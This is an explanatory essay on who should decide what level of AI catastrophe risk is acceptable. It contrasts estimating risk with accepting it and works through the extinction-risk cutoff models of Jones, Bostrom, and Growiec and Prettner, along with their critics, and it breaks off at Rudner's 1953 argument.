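# Who should decide what level of AI risk is acceptable: experts or the public?

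## What is the difference between estimating a risk and accepting it?

"Acceptable risk" is a term from the regulation of hazardous technologies such as nuclear power, food additives, industrial chemicals and, more recently, artificial intelligence. It covers both estimating how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and deciding whether to go ahead anyway. People who are good at estimating risks often end up making the decision too, and much of the literature on acceptable risk is about whether they should.

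Suppose a surgeon tells two patients that an operation carries a 2 per cent chance of death, and both believe her. One is in too much pain to work or sleep, and she books the operation. The other has the same diagnosis but gets by on painkillers and has two small children, so he declines. Neither has misunderstood the facts, so the surgeon has no error to correct. If a new trial raised the figure to 6 per cent, she should tell both patients, and both might reconsider. But she cannot work out from her training how much risk of death someone else should accept to relieve their pain.

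The surgeon's 2 per cent chance of death is a *risk estimate*, a statement of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The two patients must then decide whether to accept that risk. *Risk acceptance* is the decision to take an option knowing the risk it carries, given its benefits and the alternatives. A *tolerable risk* is one that people put up with for the sake of a benefit, on condition that somebody keeps it under control and reduces it where practicable. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994), a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses "tolerable" for risks that people accept until a better trade-off is available. An *AI catastrophe* is human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death caused by AI. These outcomes are very different, so a probability of catastrophe means little unless the reader knows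 which one it refers to.

Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* lists five technical meanings of "risk", including an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its statistical expectation value, which is roughly the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. Under the last meaning, a 2 per cent chance of one death and a 0.02 per cent chance of a hundred deaths are the same risk, since both come to 0.02 expected deaths. Many people would not regard them as the same. It is therefore safer to report probability and severity separately in a risk estimate, and to multiply them only after someone has defended doing so.

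Some AI developers and leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe, usually meaning extinction or a permanent loss of control, at several per cent or more, and development continues. If those estimates are roughly right, somebody is already accepting the risk for everyone else. Who should make that decision is a separate question from whether the estimates are right.

### Measuring risk and judging safety

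William Lowrance distinguished measuring risk from judging safety in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), a book that grew out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. He considered measuring risk an empirical activity and judging safety a normative and political one, because a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. A toxicologist can count tumours in rats and extrapolate to humans, with error bars, but she cannot determine from the data alone whether a substance is safe, because that also requires a judgement about how many tumours are too many.

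In *Public safety*, an editorial about the book in *Physics Today*, Davis (1976) told physicists that scientists and engineers "can not evaluate safety" and can only measure or estimate risk. The public or its representatives must then decide whether the risks are acceptable, and physicists get no extra say in that decision. Davis also held that only people with technical training can estimate risks definitively, which leaves the public no say in the estimates. He wanted those with the training to call newspaper editors to task for getting the numbers wrong.

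Davis also saw that a risk estimate for one option is not enough to decide on. He complained that policymakers of the time could not judge the relative safety of nuclear energy because nobody had completed comparable risk-benefit analyses for nuclear power, coal and the other sources. The experts' job therefore includes making estimates for the alternatives.

Seven years later the distinction reached the machinery of American government. Congress had asked for a study after a run of bitter fights over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances, and a committee of the Academy's operating arm produced the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The committee split regulation into risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment uses the factual base to describe what exposure to a hazard does to people's health, and for a suspected carcinogen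 it runs through up to four steps:

- hazard identification: does the chemical cause the disease at all?
- dose-response assessment: how does the probability of disease change with the dose?
- exposure assessment: how many people meet the chemical, at what doses and for how long?
- risk characterization: putting the answers together, how much disease should one expect, and how uncertain is that?

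In risk management, an agency compares the possible regulatory actions and picks one, based on the risk assessment and on engineering, economic, social and political considerations. The committee wrote that this choice "necessarily requires the use of value judgments" on matters such as the acceptability of risk and the reasonableness of the costs of control.

The National Research Council committee rejected a proposal to move risk assessors into a separate organisation from regulators, though readers sometimes think it called for such a separation. The committee thought the basic problem was a lack of good data, which a separate organisation would not fix, and that the move would make assessments slower and less suited to regulators' needs. It recommended a clear conceptual distinction between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it, supported by written assessments that state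 their assumptions and by independent scientific review. The committee also conceded that where the evidence runs out, assessors have to choose how to bridge the gap, and that policy can influence those choices. An estimate may therefore not be purely factual, but estimating a risk is still a different task from accepting it.

The committee gave the value judgment about acceptability to regulatory agencies acting under legislative mandates. Davis had given it to "the public or its representatives". An agency official arguably represents the public, though only indirectly.

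### Accepting an option

The psychologist Paul Slovic, a member of the 1983 committee, had already helped to write the most thorough study of how to decide whether a risk is acceptable. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1984 paperback) first appeared in 1980 as a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, then in 1981 as a book. Its central point is that, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks, and each option comes with risks, benefits and costs. Reviewing it in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking noticed that the book uses its title only as an adjective, as in "acceptable-risk problems", and never refers to an acceptable risk by itself.

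The surgeon's patient accepted an operation with a 2 per cent chance of death. Suppose a second surgeon then offers an operation that relieves the pain equally well with a 0.5 per cent chance of death. She switches at once, and the 2 per cent risk is no longer acceptable to her. The first operation is no more dangerous than before and she is no more timid, but she now has a better option. Her choice also depends on the benefit. If the first operation had promised only a slight improvement, she might have refused it even at 0.5 per cent.

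Fischhoff uses driving to make the same argument. A person who drives despite knowing the dangers has accepted them for that trip. She might accept more danger to pass a slow car, or reduce it by waiting until well after the bars close to drive home, if she doesn't much mind waiting. The same level of risk can seem fine in one setting and horrendous in another, and Fischhoff suggests it might be best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk".

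Regulators have found the phrase "acceptable risk" hard to give up because a fixed number is convenient. It gives engineers a target and lets inspectors check compliance without reopening the ethical question each time. Wimberly's (2015) encyclopedia entry, *Acceptable Risk*, cites as the best-known case the US Food and Drug Administration's policy of treating a product as safe if it causes cancer at a rate below one in a million. He calls the limit arbitrary and points out that some people will still die at that level. Across 300 million people, a one-in-a-million rate means about 300 cancers. Whether that is tolerable surely depends on whether the product is a new medicine or a new food colouring.

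A fixed limit also leaves out who bears a risk and why, which can make one risk less acceptable than another of the same size. Fischhoff considers a rule that caps the lifetime risk at a factory's boundary at one in a million. It treats a middle-aged employee who chose to live there for a cheap house and an escape from a nerve-racking commute the same as a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory arrived. Hansson argues in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that it matters whether I expose myself or someone else to a danger in order to earn myself a fortune, even if the expectation value is the same.

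For AI, this means that nobody can say whether a 1 per cent chance of human extinction is acceptable without knowing what benefits it would bring and what the alternatives are. If a slower programme would bring most of the same benefits at a tenth of the risk, 1 per cent is too high even for someone who values those benefits highly. But it might be the cautious choice if the only alternative carried a higher chance of extinction from some other cause. Anyone who names a tolerable percentage has made assumptions about the alternatives, whether or not they state them.

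### Three ways of reaching a decision

Fischhoff and colleagues compared three methods for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and found that each leaves a value question open.

The most familiar way to decide how much risk is acceptable is professional judgment. An engineer designing a dam chooses the size of its spillway based on her training, codes of practice and a sense of what has held up before. That choice trades the client's money against the lives of people downstream. She may make this trade very well, but the people downstream cannot inspect her reasoning, and knowing how concrete fails does not tell her how much money their safety is worth. By the time the client asks her how safe the dam should be, somebody else has already decided to build it.

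The second method, bootstrapping, uses past practice as the guide. Its proponents reason that if a society has long lived with a certain balance of risk and benefit, that balance must be roughly acceptable, and a new technology should meet it. The engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known attempt in 1969. He compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and skiing with their benefits, and concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times as high when they choose them as when others impose them. Other versions use the risks that existing laws permit, or natural background levels of a hazard.

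Inferring acceptable risk from past risks assumes that people knew about those risks, could avoid them, and struck a bargain worth repeating. Asbestos workers put up with asbestos for decades, but this is better evidence of what they knew and what other jobs they could get than of what they would have agreed to. The US Environmental Protection Agency also had difficulty using past practice when it surveyed the health risks Americans face, and the standards that government and independent bodies had set, to prepare for new rules on air pollutants. Fischhoff reports that the agency could identify no fixed level of risk as acceptable in all cases. Acceptability depended on how certain, severe and reversible the harm was, how familiar people were with the risk, whether they had taken it on voluntarily, whether they were compensated, and what the advantages and alternatives were. Past practice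 gave the agency a list of factors, but the agency still had to weigh them. This method is especially poorly suited to a technology that might cause human extinction, because extinction is irreversible and there are few comparable past bargains to copy.

Formal analysis is the most explicit of the three. The analyst lists the options, lists the possible consequences of each, attaches a probability and a value to every consequence, and combines them by a rule. In the simplest version the score of an option is

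score = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where each p is the probability of a consequence and each v is how good or bad it would be. The option with the highest score wins. In cost-benefit analysis the v's are sums of money, added up across everyone affected. Decision analysis, its close relative, takes them from the preferences of whoever has to make the decision.

This has a real advantage over a judgment made in the engineer's head, because a critic can object to a particular v. Experts can, in principle, supply the p's. But the rule doesn't determine whose values the v's should be, and it can't add an option that the analyst left off the list. Adding up across people also doesn't settle who ought to gain and who ought to lose. Suppose a project gives 99 people a benefit worth 10 each and imposes a loss of 500 on one person. The total is 990 minus 500, or 490, so the project passes. Economists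 often defend such results on the ground that the winners could compensate the loser and still come out ahead. Fischhoff replies that the winners need not actually do so, and that the losers may never have heard of the principle, let alone agreed to it. He proposes a stricter test, on which a technology's risk is societally acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. The project fails this test because one person is worse off. Choosing between the two tests is itself a question of values, which formal analysis cannot answer.

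Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that no method for choosing between risky options is value-free, and that picking a method is itself a political decision. Professional judgment gives power to the professions, bootstrapping favours existing arrangements, and formal analysis favours analysts and the people who commission them. A government that announces it will "just follow the cost-benefit analysis" has made a large part of the political decision at the start, probably with less argument than the rest will get.

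### Does it follow that the public should decide?

People who have come this far often take one more step without noticing it. Three separate claims tend to travel together:

1. Accepting a risk requires values.
2. Technical experts have no special authority over those values.
3. Therefore the public should decide.

Davis moved directly, in two consecutive sentences, from what scientists cannot do to what the public or its representatives must do. The steps in this argument should be considered separately because some are much better supported than others.

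People largely agree that accepting a risk requires values. The National Research Council included this in its definition of risk management, and the example of the two patients illustrates it.

The claim that technical experts have no special authority over those values assumes that knowing how a technology behaves does not make someone a better judge of what is worth risking for it. This assumption is plausible and modest. It still counts a toxicologist's opinion on the trade-off as one person's opinion, and it leaves open whether experts would decide well. Fischhoff challenges the weaker claim that experts merely carry out what the public wants, because he doubts that they know what it wants. He observes that risk professionals disagree with one another about the public's wishes, and that they meet the public too irregularly, and lead lives too different from the public's, to claim accurate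 knowledge of those wishes.

Grant all of that. What follows is that nobody gets to decide *because* of their technical knowledge. The expert's title to the decision fails, and the public's title still has to come from somewhere. In the meantime there are several other candidates, none of whom claims to be an expert:

- Officials. The 1983 committee left the judgment to regulatory agencies, whose authority comes from a legislature.
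- Judges. In a case about vinyl chloride, a federal court barred the Environmental Protection Agency from considering the cost or feasibility of compliance when it set the acceptable level of risk. In doing so the judges settled part of the value question themselves.
- Owners. A company that builds and pays for a technology may claim the right to decide what to do with its own property, at least until it harms someone.
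- Individuals dealing in markets. Wimberly traces this answer to Adam Smith, who thought the state too remote from people's circumstances and their differing appetites for risk to judge on their behalf. Milton Friedman and Robert Nozick argued along the same lines in the twentieth century.

Wimberly cites the philosopher Philip Pettit against the market answer. Pettit argues that people with few options, because of poverty or discrimination, get pushed into taking more risk than they would like, so the state should help police the bargains. That supports a role for officials, but not for the public. The operation example doesn't support letting the public decide either. The patient decides because it is her body and because her choice leaves the other patient free to make his.

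Someone can believe that the public's values should govern a decision without believing that the public should make it. This is roughly Fischhoff's position. He wants regulation to centre on the balance of risks and benefits for each individual, but he rejects asking every citizen about that balance as unworkable. Some technologies may expose everyone on the planet, and getting an informed judgment about a trade-off from even one person takes long, careful interviewing. The most anyone can obtain is general guidance on the kinds of trade-off most people would accept if they understood them. He says his proposal is therefore for the people but cannot be by the people, at least in the fully democratic sense. He does not think analysis can replace politics either. He writes that people legitimately care about how a decision is made as well as what it is, so offering analysis as a substitute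 for an acceptable political process will only make the quarrel worse.

Even if experts should not decide what risk is acceptable, a further premise is needed to show that the public should, and different premises imply different publics. One possible premise is that those who bear a risk must agree to it. For human extinction, that means everyone alive, including the billions who cannot vote in the countries where the leading AI companies operate. Another is that citizens are political equals, so a judgment that binds all of them should answer to all of them. An elected legislature might satisfy this, but it would represent the citizens of only one country. A third is that people are the best judges of their own values, in which case a competent agency might need only a good survey, not a vote. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 open letter, calls for strong public buy-in as well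 as scientific consensus before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its call for public buy-in needs one of these premises, or another that justifies giving the public a say, and the choice of premise determines whose buy-in would be enough.

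## Can people agree on the probability of AI catastrophe and still disagree about accepting it?

Like the surgeon's two patients, two people can agree that a new AI system has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction and still disagree widely about whether to build it. Economic models of AI risk make the reason easy to see, because whoever builds one has to write the value judgments down as numbers.

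Readers easily confuse how much risk someone would accept with how much risk they think there is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, recalls saying in 2023 that his "Faust parameter" might be as high as 0.02. He meant the probability of existential catastrophe that he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took it for his estimate of how likely AI was to cause such a catastrophe. When one of them asked him to defend that estimate, he responded with an actual estimate of about 2 per cent for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. In *On being wrong about AI*, he explains with some irony that he took the geometric mean of what his most worried friends would consider sane, about 50 per cent, and what his other friends would, about 0.1 per cent.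 Although the two figures were the same, new evidence about AI should change his estimate but would not change his Faust parameter unless it also changed how much he wanted those answers.

The Faust parameter is an example of a *risk cutoff*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still better than not, under a stated set of values. A person whose estimate is below her cutoff goes ahead. If two people share an estimate of 5 per cent but have cutoffs of 2 and 30 per cent, they will disagree about going ahead, and more research on the probability will settle the disagreement only if it moves their shared estimate below 2 or above 30 per cent. Unless otherwise noted, the probabilities in the models below are for human extinction.

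### How much extinction risk is economic growth worth?

The best-known model is by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that he published in a journal the following year. Let U(no AI) be the total welfare of society if nobody uses an advanced AI system, and U(AI) the total if people use it and survive. Extinction counts as zero. If using the system carries a one-time extinction risk of δ, its expected welfare is (1 − δ) × U(AI), and using it is better than not using it as long as that product exceeds U(no AI). The cutoff is the risk at which the two are equal:

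δ* = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI)

The highest acceptable probability of catastrophe is 50 per cent if AI would double welfare, but a little under 5 per cent if AI would raise welfare by 5 per cent. This cutoff depends on how much better AI would make life, and nobody can judge that without deciding what makes life better.

Jones measures welfare mainly by how much people consume. He uses a number called γ (gamma) for *risk aversion*, which is how strongly a person prefers a safe outcome to a gamble with the same average result. In his model, a higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, whether from $20,000 a year to $40,000 or from $2 million to $4 million. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3, a quarter as much. A person with a high γ therefore gains little from further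 doublings and has little reason to risk her life for them.

When γ is above 1, welfare also has a ceiling, however rich people become. Jones calculates this ceiling from the value Americans put on staying alive. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average annual consumption of $40,000 per person. At γ = 2, these figures imply that an average American already has six-sevenths of the welfare that infinite consumption would give her.

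In Jones's simpler model, society chooses how long to run an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. Running it for longer makes people richer and makes extinction more likely. As people get richer, they also have more to lose by dying, so at some point they should stop. The stopping rule is to keep going until a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is now the annual risk. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent annual risk, that ratio is 10. Society starts at 6, and how long it takes to reach 10 depends on γ:

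| γ | Years of running the AI | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Everyone in this table agrees about the growth rate and the annual risk, yet the best policy at γ = 1 carries a one in three chance of human extinction, while the best policy at γ = 3 is to stop after less than two and a half years. The risk estimate also matters a great deal. At an annual risk of 2 per cent, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so all three would refuse to turn the system on. Jones says he picked the two annual risks for illustration and that they are "completely made up".

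His richer model does without them. It asks what one-time risk, taken at the moment society adopts AI, would be worth running. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The cutoffs are:

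| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The row for γ = 2 can be checked by putting Jones's numbers into his formula. In the model's units, welfare is 325 without AI, 342 with 10 per cent growth and 350 with infinite consumption. Infinite consumption adds little to fast growth because people are already close to the ceiling. But if AI also halves the death rate, welfare at 10 per cent growth rises to 458, because people live much longer at close to that ceiling. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. People may soon have enough money that they wouldn't risk death for more, but this is much less true when the gain is a lower risk of death later.

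The table also shows that people's values determine which facts they should care about. Economists disagree strongly about whether AI will produce rapid growth. This question is crucial for someone with γ near 1, because going from fast growth to infinite consumption raises her cutoff from 35 to 93 per cent. Someone with γ = 2 can almost ignore it and should instead ask medical researchers how many deaths AI could prevent, and whether a less dangerous system could prevent most of them.

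### Why poorer people might accept more risk

Two people can agree on the probability of catastrophe and be equally averse to risk, but still disagree about accepting it because one of them is poorer. Jones points out that extra consumption is worth more to people who have little, so people in poor countries, and poor people in rich ones, would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards.

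In his formula, with γ = 2 and the higher annual risk of 2 per cent, the average American refuses to use AI at all, but someone who consumes half as much would run it for a little over five years and accept a total extinction risk of about 10 per cent. She values a year of life at only 2.5 times her yearly consumption, which is less than the ratio of growth to risk, 5, so using AI is still worth the risk to her.

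Handing the decision to the public would therefore not necessarily produce a more cautious answer, since billions of people worldwide have much less income to lose than the typical AI researcher or regulator. But the calculation assumes that AI makes everyone richer at the same rate. If the gains went mostly to the owners of AI companies, a farmer in Malawi would face the same chance of death for a much smaller gain, and she would have good reason to be more cautious than the calculation implies.

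### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the benefits of AI in years of life. He compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that is popular among critics of AI development. The patient might die on the operating table, but the disease will kill him without the operation, and if it works he gains many years of better health. About 170,000 people die every day from ageing, disease and other causes, and Bostrom argues that those deaths would continue if humanity decided not to build superintelligence.

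His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would produce medicine good enough to hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases expected remaining life when

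(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If successful AI would extend remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the cutoff is 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. Bostrom also lets the quality of life vary. If those 60 years were twice as good as the years people would otherwise have, the cutoff would rise to about 67 per cent.

The choice between now and never is unrealistic, since a patient can often wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom's later models therefore ask when to launch. While people wait, safety research lowers the risk, but about one person in forty dies each year. His formula for the best launch date implies that, if the risk starts high enough to make waiting worthwhile, society should launch once it has fallen to

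(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The model then recommends waiting about nine years and launching with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. If safety research halved the risk every year, it would recommend launching after about four years, at a risk of 3.4 per cent.

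Bostrom then adds complications:

- If people care less about years of life that lie further in the future, it usually pays to wait longer, because the centuries that AI might add count for less.
- If life after AI is much better as well as longer, it pays to launch sooner.
- If people are averse to gambling with their lifespans, it pays to wait longer. He notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. (His measure of this is also called γ, but it applies to years of life and not to consumption, so his value of 0.26 is not comparable with Jones's 1, 2 and 3.)
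- If safety research goes fastest once a finished system exists to study, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.
- If safety tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, no launch date fixed in advance is best. The developer should launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their plans.

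Bostrom says that his analysis does not, on its own, imply any particular policy. He has also told readers that the simple model is meant to show only that, under its stated assumptions, launching would increase life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. The distinction is important, although the paper obscured it by titling two of its tables "Acceptable AI-risk". The effect of a launch on life expectancy is a factual question, but whether the launch is acceptable depends on whether the goal should be to maximise the life expectancy of people now alive. The model assumes this goal without arguing for it.

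### What Bostrom's critics say

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström first objects that Bostrom's argument counts only people now alive. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström calls it a deniability clause, because it allows Bostrom to publish an argument for haste and then disown it as merely the result of a calculation. The restriction is surprising because Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that even very long delays in technological development could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction, since so many people might live in the future. Bostrom has replied to critics that he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered, but that if ethics is complicated, it helps to study one part at a time.

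That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means nobody should treat the 97 per cent figure as advice until they have decided how much the missing parts matter.

Häggström's other main objection is that the model counts people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. If someone asked the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he thinks she would reject 95 per cent, 20 per cent and even 1 per cent as absurd. This is his guess and not a survey result, but if he is right, the model doesn't reflect the values of the people whose well-being it counts. Bostrom could answer that people are confused about how much they would enjoy a long and healthy life. Häggström regards that answer as paternalism, and as a particularly bad kind if it means accepting a large chance that everybody dies.

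The comparison with surgery has another limit besides the question of whether everyone must consent. A patient who dies in surgery is survived by his children, his country and the rest of humanity, but in Bostrom's case a failed operation leaves nobody alive.

Both Bostrom and Jones leave this difference out of their calculations. Jones says that his model treats 10 per cent of the population dying as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of extinction, since each person has a 10 per cent chance of death either way. He adds that many people feel the two are not equivalent, and that accounting for this could lower the cutoffs. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the probability in his model can also be read as the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 of every 100 people would be acceptable under his simple model as long as the other four could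 expect to live for 1,400 years, a result most people would find monstrous.

When a reader raised a similar case, Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, and that the lottery leaves the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. Both points are fair, but the simple model can't account for either because it counts only expected years. Someone who thinks extinction is even worse than the lottery, because it also ends human history, should reject the model's cutoff even more firmly.

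### What happens if future people count?

In this report's own illustration, which comes from neither Jones nor Bostrom, 8 billion people would each live 40 more years without AI, a total of 0.32 trillion years of life. With successful AI, they would each live 1,400 more years, or 11.2 trillion in total. The cutoff probability of catastrophe is then 1 − 0.32/11.2, or about 97 per cent, as in Bostrom's model.

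Now suppose that humanity has a future beyond the people alive today. Add 1,000 trillion years of life to both outcomes, which is what a population of today's size would live through in 125,000 years. Extinction would destroy all of it. Without AI the total is 1,000.32 trillion years, and with successful AI it is 1,011.2 trillion. The cutoff becomes

1 − 1,000.32 / 1,011.2 ≈ 1.1 per cent

Nobody has learned anything new about AI, and the benefits to people now alive are the same as before. The only difference is that the calculation now includes everything extinction would cost. Some people would rather give future lives a reduced weight than count them fully or not at all, and the cutoff falls steadily as that weight goes up:

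| Weight of a future year of life compared with a present one | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 9.8% |
| 100% | 1.1% |

The two people who agree on a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still give different weight to future people. If one gives them a tenth of the weight of present people and the other gives them equal weight, the first should accept the risk and the second should refuse it.

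The illustration makes two assumptions that favour caution. It assumes that humanity would be safe without AI. If there were a 5 per cent chance that something else would destroy humanity's future, and AI would remove that danger, the cutoff at full weight would be about 6 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent. It also assumes that AI does nothing for future people. If AI doubled the number of years they would live, the cutoff would go back up to about 50 per cent.

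Jones finds the same reversal when he gives the future more weight by lowering his model's discount rate. With infinite consumption, γ = 2 and no change in the death rate, this lowers the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. So concern for future people does not always favour caution when the choice is between using AI now and never using it.

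Counting future people favours caution when waiting is possible. If society can build the same AI fifty years later at a much lower risk, future people lose almost nothing by the delay, because nearly all of them will live after it is over. The delay mostly harms people alive today, some of whom will die before AI brings new medicine. This is why a view that counts only existing people favours speed so strongly, and why it matters so much whether the alternative to building AI now is building it later or never.

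### Which inputs are facts and which are values?

Some of the inputs to these models are empirical, so evidence could in principle show them to be wrong. They include how fast the economy would grow with and without AI, how many deaths AI would prevent, how likely it is to cause extinction and how quickly safety research reduces that risk. Whether there are other ways to get the same benefits is also an empirical question. Bostrom accepts that the best date to launch superintelligence could be much later if effective anti-ageing treatments were about to arrive without it. Experts have an obvious advantage in answering all of these questions, even if their answers are still very uncertain.

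Other inputs are value judgments that evidence alone cannot settle, such as how much future people should count, whether a year of life should matter less because it comes later, and whether extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. The table below shows how much the result changes when each kind of input changes and the rest of the same model is held fixed.

| Input | Change | Highest extinction risk accepted | Kind of input |
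|---|---|---|---|
| Annual extinction risk (Jones, γ = 1) | 1% to 2% | 33% to 0% | Empirical |
| Death rate with AI (Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth) | 1% to 0.5% | 4.9% to 29% | Empirical |
| Remaining years of life with AI (Bostrom) | 60 to 1,400 | 33% to 97% | Empirical |
| Weight of future people (author's illustration) | None to full | 97% to 1.1% | Evaluative |
| Discounting (Jones, γ = 2, infinite consumption) | Baseline to weaker | 7.1% to 3.1% | Evaluative |
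| Risk aversion (Jones, 10% growth) | γ of 1.01 to 3 | 35% to 1.9% | Disputed |

In the illustration, changing the factual assumptions, such as whether AI halves the death rate, moves the cutoff for acceptable risk about as much as changing the values does. Good evidence on that question could bring together many people who now disagree. But it could not bring everyone together, because people who agree on all the facts in the illustration can still have cutoffs anywhere from 1.1 to 97 per cent.

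The acceptable level of risk depends partly on how the benefits are distributed. Suppose that successful AI gives 1,400 years of life to a tenth of the population and leaves everyone else with the 40 they would have had anyway. Average remaining life is then 176 years, so a rule that adds up years across people permits up to a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. The nine-tenths who gain nothing should accept no risk if they care only about their own lifespans, so the cutoff is zero on Fischhoff's stricter test, which a technology must pass for each person separately. Choosing a cutoff therefore requires both a factual estimate of who would get the life-extending medicine, which is hard to make, and a value judgement about whether large gains for some can justify a risk to the rest.

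People who want to give priority to the worst off must also decide who the worst off are. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor would generally gain from an earlier launch, so giving them priority favours speed. But some people think that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. On that view, the young have the stronger claim because they could lose a normal lifespan if the launch goes wrong, so society should wait longer. Bostrom rejects this view and cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it can't show how much a society should risk the lives of 20-year-olds to extend the lives of the old.

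### Spending money to reduce the risk

People who disagree about whether to accept a risk may still agree that somebody should reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the figure of about $10 million that American policymakers use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He finds that spending at least 1 per cent of output every year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

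The last condition makes this result useful because it means that somebody who cares only about people now alive, and who might accept a large extinction risk for the sake of longer lives, should still want to pay a lot to reduce the risk. How much to pay depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which is an empirical question. But some risk will probably remain after safety researchers have done what they can, and somebody will still have to decide whether to accept it.

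### Whose risk aversion should count?

Risk aversion is the hardest input to classify. There is a good case for calling it empirical, since economists estimate it from how people save, work and insure themselves, and a benevolent government might reasonably use those estimates instead of inventing its own. Growiec and Prettner (2025) take this approach in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where they ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for the faster growth that might follow if AI took over the main decisions in the economy. They test values of risk aversion from 0.7 to 2, which cover the reasonable estimates in the literature, and prefer values above 1 because most of the estimates they cite are above 1. At those values, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all unless the risk could be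 eliminated. At values of 1 or below, welfare has no upper limit and the gamble can look worthwhile, though the planner would still pay a lot to make it safer.

But the estimates come from decisions about money and ordinary risks. Growiec and Prettner warn that the way people spread their spending over time may be a poor guide to how much existential risk they would accept, and they call the subject uncharted territory. They also suggest that a person may accept a higher risk of death than humanity should accept of extinction, because when one person dies, others survive and have children. An estimate that correctly predicts how much life insurance people buy could therefore still be wrong for deciding how much AI risk to accept.

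Even if risk aversion could be measured perfectly, it varies between people, so someone would have to decide whether to use the average, the median or the value held by more cautious people, and whether people's actual attitudes should govern at all. Jones is uneasy about values of 1 or below partly because they imply that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption, which he says "strikes me as unappealing". He is probably right, but he is making a moral judgment when he judges the parameter by whether he can accept its implications.

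Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, rather than economists or a benevolent planner, will decide whether to accept the risk. They think the public record of such people suggests an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Competition may push these leaders to accept even more of it. Humanity could then act as if it were much less risk averse than the average person, even if the leaders and everyone else agreed on the probability of extinction.

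## Are experts' probability estimates free of value judgments?

Jones and Bostrom both treat the probability of catastrophe as a number for experts to supply, and leave value judgments to other inputs. Lowrance and Davis divided the work similarly. The two tasks are fully separate only if scientists can measure a risk without deciding which mistakes would be worse. Philosophers of science have debated whether that is possible since the 1950s, mostly using examples from medicine and toxicology. Their arguments also apply to AI researchers' estimates of the probability of human extinction.

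### How much evidence is enough?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that value judgments are part of a scientist's job:

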